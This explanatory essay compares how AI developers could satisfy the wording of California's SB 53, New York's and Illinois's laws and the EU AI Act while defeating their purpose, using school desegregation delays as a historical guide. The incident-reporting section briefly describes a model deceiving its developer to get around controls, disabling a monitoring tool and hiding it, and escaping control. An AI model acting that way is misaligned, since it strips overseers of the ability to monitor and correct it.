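# How AI developers could obey safety laws and defeat their purpose: evidence from desegregation

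## What does it mean to obey a rule and defeat its purpose?

The letter of a rule is what its words require, and its purpose is the change its makers wanted. For example, a law might require restaurants to display a hygiene certificate so that fewer people fall ill. An owner who dislikes the law can often put up the certificate without changing anything in the kitchen.

American schools, universities and hospitals did much the same when courts and Congress told them to end racial segregation. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, some Southern officials openly defied the ruling. Others waited, admitted a handful of Black pupils, or adopted plans that changed very little. The federal government then tried one method of enforcement after another. *From Brown to Busing* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2007) reports that within two decades of the ruling, the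 South had the most integrated schools in the country.

Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since written safety rules for AI companies, and some of those companies may respond as the school boards did. The laws use a few technical terms. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 applies the term to anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates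 AI models, counted twelve companies that had done so by March 2025.

### Avoision

"Avoision" is conduct that stays within a rule's wording, works against its intent and costs less than real compliance. The word combines "avoidance" and "evasion" and has a history in tax. In 1979 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, published a book called *Tax Avoision*. According to the British tax text *Tax Avoidance*, the economists who wrote the book saw no economic distinction between avoidance, which is lawful, and evasion, which is not.

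Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied the idea to the EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence. They admit a behaviour to their list only if it meets three criteria:

1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs contrary to the law's intent in one way or another.
3. It is economically rational, meaning that it gives the firm some benefit, such as lower costs, that compliance would not.

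The third criterion helps predict when avoision will occur. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that making some AI systems comply with the Act could cost as much as €400,000, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. The high costs discourage full compliance and the heavy fines discourage breaking the letter of the law, so a firm has an incentive to satisfy only the Act's wording. Their paper is mostly a forecast, because in mid-2025 they found little documented avoision of the Act and argued largely from older cases in other industries.

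Avoision is easy to confuse with unlawful evasion and open defiance, but both of those break the letter of a rule. Unlawful evasion usually does so in secret, as when a developer promises certain tests in its framework, skips them and says that it ran them. An example of open defiance is the campaign of "massive resistance" to the Supreme Court that Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia called on the Southern states to organise in February 1956, which the Equal Justice Initiative's *Resistance to Racial Integration* describes.

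A third behaviour that resembles avoidance is good-faith disagreement about an unclear rule. Lawyers have argued for decades over an imaginary law that reads "No vehicles in the park". The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) discusses whether it forbids a pushchair, a drone, an ambulance, or an army truck on a plinth as a war memorial. The same problem arises in AI law. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million for a developer that violates its own framework, yet what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company that reads an ambiguous sentence in its own favour may be avoiding the law or may honestly think the sentence means that, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. One clue is whether the company keeps to its reading when that reading works against it.

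Avoision does not require lying. Katz and Sandroni's *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (2022) argues that people circumvent the law openly and that no reasonable legal system can stop them. It models law as a function that takes a person's options and returns the lawful ones. For example, someone under deadly attack may not lawfully kill the attacker if they can escape, but may if their only other option is to die. A person who deliberately removes their own escape route therefore changes what the law permits without breaking it. Adding an option can have the same effect.

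Katz and Sandroni prove that a legal system is immune to all such moves only if it ranks every conceivable option on one scale and always treats the highest-ranked available options as the lawful ones. No single ranking fits the way real law treats the following three choices. The law excuses a man who helps rob a bank to escape severe pain, but not one who does so to save a manuscript, and it lets a man choose freely between suffering the pain and losing the manuscript.

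The theorem shows that some manoeuvre will always exist, but not how much damage a given one does or how many firms will use it. Still, it counts against the common view that loopholes are just drafting mistakes. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, Katz argues that the gap between a law's letter and its spirit cannot fully explain loopholes, because people who want to deceive often prefer a misleading truth to a lie even when no statute is involved.

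Clearer rules may even help firms stay just within the legal limit. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from doing more than the law asks to ignoring it. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of firms kept the risk in their conduct at the legal limit or within a small margin below it. Under a precise, machine-readable rule, 41.1% did, and harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202 on the model's own scale. Xufeng He chose the cost and harm of each strategy by hand, so the result shows that precise rules can have this effect but doesn't estimate how real companies behave.

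### Four tactics

Suppose a law requires any company selling a large AI model to publish a safety plan and follow it. The legislators want companies to check each model for dangerous abilities before selling it, and to hold it back if it has any. Suppose also that four companies would rather not hold back any models.

Alder chooses delay, which means postponing when a duty takes effect. It lobbies for a later start date, then sues and asks the court to suspend the law during the case, and finally publishes its plan on the last permitted day, after selling three models without one.

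Birch publishes its plan on time. The plan is two pages long and commits the company to "consider serious risks before each release". An employee spends an afternoon on this before each release. Birch has published and followed a plan, but it releases its models exactly as it would have without the law. This is token compliance, which means doing the least that a company can present as compliance.

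Cedar offers a substitute programme, which it presents as equal to what the law ordered. It endows a university institute for AI safety and tells the regulator that the institute will do more good than any plan. The research may be excellent, but nobody has tested Cedar's models. Cedar also runs the risk, which Birch does not, of having broken the rule, because it has done so unless the law allows the exchange or someone with authority accepts it.

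Dunmore reads the law's first line again and notices the word "selling". It gives its model away and charges customers for the computers that run it. Dunmore has left the law's coverage, the set of organisations, products and events to which a rule applies. (Yew and colleagues divide this territory more finely, into moves aimed at a law's scope, its exemptions and its categories.)

None of the four companies has lied. A company can also combine the tactics, and Alder may well publish something like Birch's two pages once its lawsuit fails. Delay is the hardest tactic to judge from outside, because lobbying and litigation are also the proper ways to contest a bad law. A company may sue because it thinks the statute is unconstitutional, and it may be right, but that doesn't make the models it sells in the meantime any safer.

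### How people infer a purpose

A critic who accuses Birch of defeating the law's purpose has to say what that purpose was. Evidence of it usually comes from the findings legislators write into the statute, the record of how the bill changed before it passed, and the harm that prompted the law.

SB 53 has all of these. Its findings cite concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through misuse or malfunction. Its definitions describe the feared harm as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, gives the history. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, was "much narrower", and legislators then narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement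 for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Two lawyers could disagree about Birch's two pages. One says that the law exists to prevent mass deaths and that Birch has defeated that purpose. The other replies that legislators removed the audits on purpose and that the bill, in the committee's words, "does not prescribe any particular standards". She adds that AGORA's text gives the Legislature's intent as "to create more transparency" and leaves safety partly to the due care of developers. The findings also mention competition, public trust and sparing smaller companies a burden. She concludes that Birch is doing what the Legislature's compromise allows.

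Judges divide in a similar way. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator was trying to achieve, while textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would mean by the words. The Congressional Research Service explains that both look for an objective intent because the legislature's actual intent is usually unknowable. A legislature is many people, most of whom never thought about the case before the court, and they sometimes accept vague wording to reach a compromise. The AI Act presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Yew and colleagues find a "dual purpose" throughout its history, to promote innovation and to protect people, so a firm that escapes an obligation can always claim to be promoting innovation.

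An accusation of avoision can be more than a matter of taste, even when people disagree about a law's purpose. The accusation is strongest when the conduct fails on the most modest reading of that purpose as well as the ambitious one. Even if SB 53 is only about transparency, a framework from which readers learn nothing defeats its purpose.

### The desegregation record

School desegregation went through five main legal steps:

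- 1954: In *Brown v. Board of Education* the Supreme Court ruled segregation by law in public schools unconstitutional.
- 1955: In a second ruling, *Brown II*, the Court told federal district judges to oversee desegregation "with all deliberate speed".
- 1964 to 1965: The Civil Rights Act let the Justice Department sue school districts and barred discrimination by bodies that took federal money, and a 1965 education act greatly increased that money.
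- 1968: The U.S. Supreme Court's *Green v. County School Board* required a plan that "promises realistically to work now".
- 1971: In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* the Court approved busing pupils between neighbourhoods to achieve racial balance.

The phrase "with all deliberate speed" in the 1955 decree was vague enough for many states to stall, according to DocsTeach's teaching edition, *Judgment, Brown v. Board*. In 1968 the Supreme Court judged a Virginia county's plan against that decree. The county let each pupil choose a school, and the Court asked whether this was in fact producing a nondiscriminatory system.

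*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws principles for AI regulators from the history of industrial safety, including technical expertise and adaptive frameworks. Desegregation is more useful for studying how an organisation behaves when it does not want the rule to succeed. By 1964, a decade after *Brown*, nearly 75% of Southern districts still had no Black pupils in school with white ones.

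School boards also knew far more than the people checking on them. *Brown II* gave school authorities "primary responsibility" for solving local problems and left judges to consider whether those authorities were acting in good faith (*Key Excerpts from the Majority Opinion, Brown II*). When the federal education department began to review plans in 1965, it lacked the staff and money to check what was happening inside schools. AI regulators start from a similar position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits.

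The case is unusual because the same reluctant institutions faced several kinds of enforcement in turn, and people counted the results. At first, families sued one district at a time. Then the federal government attached conditions to its funding, and then courts began to judge desegregation plans by their effects. Through 1964, an organisation of Southern newspaper editors counted the Black pupils who attended school with white pupils, and federal surveys later recorded enrolment by race at each school. Cascio and colleagues used these sources to assemble figures for nearly every Southern district between 1956 and 1976.

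A school district could satisfy the letter of desegregation without serving its purpose. In 1960, only 3.2% of Southern districts had any Black pupils in school with whites. Those districts counted as desegregated, yet more than 98% of their Black pupils still attended all-Black schools. Counting desegregated districts would therefore have shown progress that had reached almost no Black children.

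The evidence about causes is weaker. Unlike AI companies, school boards were public bodies under a constitutional command, and the methods of enforcement overlapped. Most of the desegregation that Cascio and colleagues observed was complete by 1970, after new federal money, stricter federal guidelines and tougher court rulings had all arrived within a few years. They do not attribute the change to any one of the three.

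## What do AI safety laws require of developers?

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models must follow two laws written for those models. California's SB 53 has applied since January, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois.

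The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a text that is largely California's, and she signed the final amendment in March 2026. The final version drops the third-party audit that earlier drafts required. Illinois then used the same text and added an audit requirement.

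### Coverage, duties and penalties

The 10^26 operations in SB 53's threshold include the original training run and any later training the developer adds. Among developers above the threshold, the state laws define a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework. Smaller ones must still report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue faces no fine for neglecting its duties under these Acts.

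The European threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, according to a compliance summary of the *EU AI Act*. The Act uses the term for dangers that could spread widely through society. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

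The legal texts compared below are AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and two articles of the EU Act: *Article 55* on duties and the European Commission's *Article 101* on fines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
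| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin in 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Coverage threshold | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | More than 10^25 operations for the systemic-risk duties |
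| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents | California's duties, plus registration with the state | California's duties, plus registration and a yearly audit | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; protect models from theft; report incidents |
| Author of the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The developer | The Act sets goals; a Code of Practice or the developer's own method supplies the detail |
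| Checker | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Auditor hired by the developer; state emergency agency; Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | "Without undue delay" |
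| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover risks a European fine of up to €300 million, or 3% of turnover (the Act's 7% maximum applies to other breaches). In California the same company risks $1 million per violation, and SB 53 doesn't say whether skipping the same promised test on three models is one violation or three. In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

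The laws also give regulators different powers. SB 53 itself gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model or to demand the evidence behind a developer's summary. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. No state official can use these laws to stop a release because the model is dangerous, but the EU's AI Office can do so under the AI Act. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, lists powers to request information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures against a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office says its "first tool of choice" is talks with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and that it reserves its formal powers for when talks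 are not enough.

### What the duties leave to the developer

An American developer's central duty is to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including dangerous capabilities, security against theft, and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Neither state specifies which approaches are good enough.

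The state laws define catastrophic risk but let developers choose how to test for it. Such a risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. One company might give its model a written exam in virology, while another might watch whether novices can complete laboratory work with the model's help. Both could say they had assessed biological risk, although the second test would reveal far more. Developers must also judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and they may leave out information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

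European law requires more here. *Article 55* requires evaluation with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The law also covers a broader range of risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

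Under SB 53, the developer defines the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk and chooses what precautions to take at that level. Because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, large developers have an incentive to make vague commitments. A company that promises to withhold any model scoring above 50% on a particular test could be fined for releasing one that scores 60%, whereas a promise to weigh the results carefully is very hard to break.

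The developer may also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not require the state to approve the change or find the justification persuasive.

California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and precautions, and to state with each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

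From 2028, the Illinois Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's framework and disclosure duties, and assesses its internal controls. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer set its danger thresholds in the right place, so an honest auditor could find that a developer had complied even if its framework was weak.

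SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define substantial modification, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. Companies update models often. If a developer makes a small change every two weeks and treats none of them as substantial, the model on sale after a year may behave very differently from the one in the published report.

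A related problem in the EU is that companies adapting someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, because European Commission guidance says that not every modification or round of extra training should count as creating a new model.

The state laws cover models that developers use internally, whether or not they later release them. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it. The developer must also explain in its framework how it reviews its precautions before using a model "extensively" internally, but the laws don't define how much use is extensive.

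**When an event is reportable.** The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
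- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Many incidents that sound alarming are not on the list. If thieves copy a complete frontier model and nobody is hurt, the theft alone does not require a report. If a model disables a monitoring tool and hides this, the developer must report it only if the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and its staff may be the only people who know what happened. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this gap a mistake.

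The reporting deadlines also depend on the developer's judgement. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a company still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not discovered one. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because their 72 hours begin, at the latest, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU's *Article 55* requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay but sets no number of days.

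Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

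### How the European code works

The American laws mostly require developers to describe and disclose what they do. The EU Act requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which means adequate mitigation has to be defined. Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a provider can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the Code's three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models.

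Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses is still bound by the underlying duty and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, and it must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Developers have some choice of method, but the AI Office has the right to judge the method they choose. California's law has no step at which an official decides whether a framework is adequate.

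For a year from August 2025, the Commission received information and held compliance talks but could not impose fines. It can now fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider is complying. The EU has postponed some other parts of the AI Act, but not these powers.

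### The federal arrangement

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government may get access to a model up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

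The government has also acted outside the voluntary process. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Both models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

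This arrangement can stop a release, which the state laws cannot do. But in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers can't easily exploit the wording of an unpublished standard, but outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently or whether it concerns safety at all.

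Federal rules could replace parts of the state ones. All three states allow regulators to recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer that meets the recognised standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. Illinois extends this to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

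### What the lawmakers wanted

In SB 53's findings, the California legislature said that developers' voluntary reporting was not always "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It called for standardised, objective reporting so that the government can monitor emerging dangers. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's focus as "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". On that account, a developer that publishes documents without becoming more careful has done only part of what the committee expected.

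The law also directs courts, in one of its last clauses, to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". California's Attorney General could cite this clause against a company that relies on a narrow reading, but a judge would still have to decide which of the law's several purposes comes first.

New York's law repeats most of the findings in California's. New York's regulator may write rules and consider extra reporting requirements where these would serve safety and transparency "consistent with the underlying purpose" of the law. This could help the state close gaps without new legislation. The Illinois Act has no findings section, so evidence of its purpose must come from elsewhere. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker spoke of "thoughtful guardrails in ways that benefit both industry and the public", the Springfield Business Journal reported.

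The EU's aim is more demanding. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the law is meant to ensure that general-purpose AI models "are safe and trustworthy", so a company could be entirely open about a dangerous model and still defeat the law's purpose.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that SB 53 exists largely to generate evidence. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what the companies claim. A working group convened by the governor first outlined this "trust but verify" approach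 in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025.

If that is the purpose, uninformative compliance is especially damaging, because each vague framework or missing incident report deprives the next legislature of the information that was supposed to justify starting with a light law. SB 53 also provides little verification, since the state depends heavily on what developers and their employees choose to send it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

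### Why the duties are flexible

The usual argument for flexible duties is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A law that named particular tests in 2025 might have required developers to keep running them long after every new model was getting the same result. Because definitions can also become outdated, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developer.

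Legislators also knew less about these models than the developers, who employ many of the people who understand them. Several developers had already written safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring frameworks by law was easier than inventing a safety standard, and it legally bound companies to promises they could previously drop at will.

Politics also shaped SB 53, because after the veto of SB 1047 the sponsors needed a bill that the governor would sign. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Politics and uncertainty about the technology are compatible explanations, but they fit different parts of the law. Uncertainty is a good reason not to write a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a poor reason to drop the independent audits once in the bill,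 because audits would have produced more of the evidence that legislators lacked.

A shortage of auditors is a better reason for waiting. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors under the Illinois law at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. Illinois responded by passing the requirement in 2026 and giving companies until 2028 to meet it.

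## How does delay defeat a mandate?

A school board that wanted to keep its schools segregated after 1954 could accept that segregation must end and argue about when, without defying the courts. The U.S. Supreme Court made this possible in its follow-up ruling, *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955) (*Brown II*), which ordered desegregation but set no date. Lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation behind the cases, had proposed the word "forthwith". According to the Library of Congress's *With All Deliberate Speed*, Chief Justice Earl Warren preferred Justice Felix Frankfurter's suggestion, "with all deliberate speed", and the Court adopted it.

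The rest of the ruling was stricter than that phrase suggests. Boards had to make "a prompt and reasonable start" and prove that they needed any extra time. Judges could consider practical problems with buildings, buses, staff and attendance areas, but they could not accept disagreement with desegregation as a reason for delay. However, a board had to justify a delay in court only if somebody sued.

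### Pupil placement laws

By 1958, ten Southern states had passed laws requiring school boards to assign each pupil individually, using criteria that did not mention race. North Carolina's law dates from March 1955 and was the model for Alabama's, according to EJI's *Supreme Court Allows Alabama to Evade Mandate for Racial Integration*.

Old Fort, North Carolina, shows how such a law caused delay. In August 1955, Black parents took their children to the town's school, which turned them away. The parents then petitioned the school board as a group, and the board refused in January 1956. In May, the state's supreme court dismissed their appeal because the law let parents apply only for their own children. In July, their lawyers asked the board what it was doing to admit Black pupils. The board's secretary replied that the board had had no reason to act because no Black child had applied for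 the coming year.

The families also asked the federal courts for help. In November 1956, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Carson v. Warlick* that they had to finish the board's procedure first, because schools admit children "as individuals, not as a class or group". Fifteen months after the families first went to the school, no court had decided whether the board was discriminating. The judges let families skip the state courts once the board had refused them, and warned against "dilatory tactics". But each family still had to put its own name on an application, at a time when segregationists often threatened Black people who asserted their rights.

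Alabama's law gave boards many more grounds for refusal. They had to consider a pupil's "psychological qualification", home environment and morals, along with the risk of "economic retaliation" in the community. In August 1957, four Black families in Birmingham asked for places in the schools nearest their homes. The superintendent made the children take tests and then interviewed their parents. The law required the board to answer within 30 days, but the board never answered.

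The families sued. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham Board of Education* (1958), three judges of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama agreed that the board had missed its deadline, but they upheld the law. The families needed to show that the board had turned the children away because of race, and they could not because the board had given no reason. As far as the judges knew, the classrooms or the buses could have been full. The judges also presumed that board members would keep their oaths to obey the Constitution.

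In November 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham Board of Education*, in one sentence and "upon the limited grounds" the lower court had used. Families could still try to prove that a board was applying the law unfairly. Yet according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in May 1963 another federal judge in Birmingham told Black families to go through the placement procedure before suing. An appeals court overruled him that July, almost six years after the first four families petitioned.

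### Nashville's twelve-year plan

The school board in Nashville, Tennessee, admitted from the start that segregation was unlawful. The Sixth Circuit's *Kelley v. Board of Education of City of Nashville* (1959) recounts what the board did next. Families sued in September 1955, and the board asked for time to study the problem. A year later it asked for a postponement because the state legislature might pass relevant laws. After the legislature passed some, the board twice proposed keeping separate schools for parents who preferred them. The district judge rejected both proposals and refused to dismiss the case under Tennessee's pupil placement law. In June 1958, he approved a plan to desegregate one grade a year.

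Desegregation had already begun with first grade in September 1957, so at one grade a year it would reach twelfth grade in 1968. The plan did nothing for Black pupils who were already past first grade when it began. A child then in second grade moved up to third just as the plan reached second, and would stay a year ahead of it until leaving school.

The surrounding county adopted the same timetable, and by May 1962 desegregation had reached only the fifth grade in both systems (Southern School News, *Davidson County’s Gradual Plan Upheld by Federal Appeals Court*, 1962). That year the Sixth Circuit defended a similar plan in Knoxville, reasoning that lawsuits from pupils in later grades could disrupt it and that some pupils would have to give up individual rights "for the good of many".

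Few children changed schools even in the first grade. Nashville had about 1,400 Black first-graders, and its new attendance zones made 115 of them eligible for formerly white schools. The plan let pupils transfer out of a school that had previously served the other race, and 105 of the 115 did. That left ten Black children, about 0.7% of the city's Black first-graders, in formerly white schools. All 55 white children zoned for Black schools also transferred out.

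The parents of the 105 had asked for those transfers, but they were hardly free to choose. On the first day of integration, somebody bombed a school that had one Black pupil, and the district judge described "a reign of terror" among parents of young children. The Supreme Court struck down race-based transfer rules of this kind in 1963.

The board had some honest reasons for going slowly. In an anonymous questionnaire, 37 of Nashville's 38 elementary school principals favoured a gradual plan. The superintendent pointed to the violence and confusion of the first year. But the violence came from opponents of desegregation, so a slower timetable gave them part of what they wanted. The Supreme Court had also said in *Brown II* that disagreement with desegregation could not justify delay.

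### Suing every district

Most Southern school boards did not need a placement procedure or a twelve-year plan, because nobody had taken them to court. By 1964 the NAACP had helped bring only 30 cases, according to Cascio and colleagues. Its lawyers could not sue a district on their own behalf, so they had to find local families willing to take the risk. Some boards that were ready to desegregate may also have waited for a court order to satisfy segregationist voters.

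In 1960, 3.2% of Southern districts had any Black pupils in school with whites, and by 1964 only about a quarter did. By then courts had ordered plans in 7% of districts, and another 19% had desegregated voluntarily. Even in those districts, the plans required only token changes in certain grades.

The district figures suggest that weak enforcement prolonged segregation more than the words "with all deliberate speed" did. A fixed deadline would have put little pressure on a board that did not expect anyone to sue. The wording did help boards that were already in court, as Nashville's was. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education* (1969), a justice blamed the continued segregation largely on that wording, and the Court began to demand immediate desegregation soon afterwards.

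### Postponing AI rules

The AI safety laws set deadlines, so a company that wants more time can ask legislators to postpone a deadline, try to have the law overridden, or miss the deadline.

In 2026, the EU postponed some of the AI Act's deadlines. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). Companies were due to comply with many of these rules from 2 August 2026, but a new regulation moved that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Another group of high-risk rules, for AI built into products such as medical devices, now applies from August 2028.

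In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. When the Commission proposed the postponement that November, its main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on its vote, describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

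Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights replied that the changes weakened protections people had been promised. A rule that starts in December 2027 does not help a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects earlier that year. The postponement also disappointed some people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the EU has postponed them without fixing them.

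The Commission's reason is practical, like the problems with buildings and buses that *Brown II* let judges consider. Companies struggle to prepare for an inspection before the standard is finished. But companies help to write these standards, so those that want a later deadline have little reason to hurry. The timing also rewarded firms that had waited. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the old deadline. By then a careful company had probably paid for most of its preparations, while a competitor that had counted on a postponement had saved the money.

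Frontier developers gained much less from the change. The companies' letter had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, but those rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. From December 2026, the same package also bans AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

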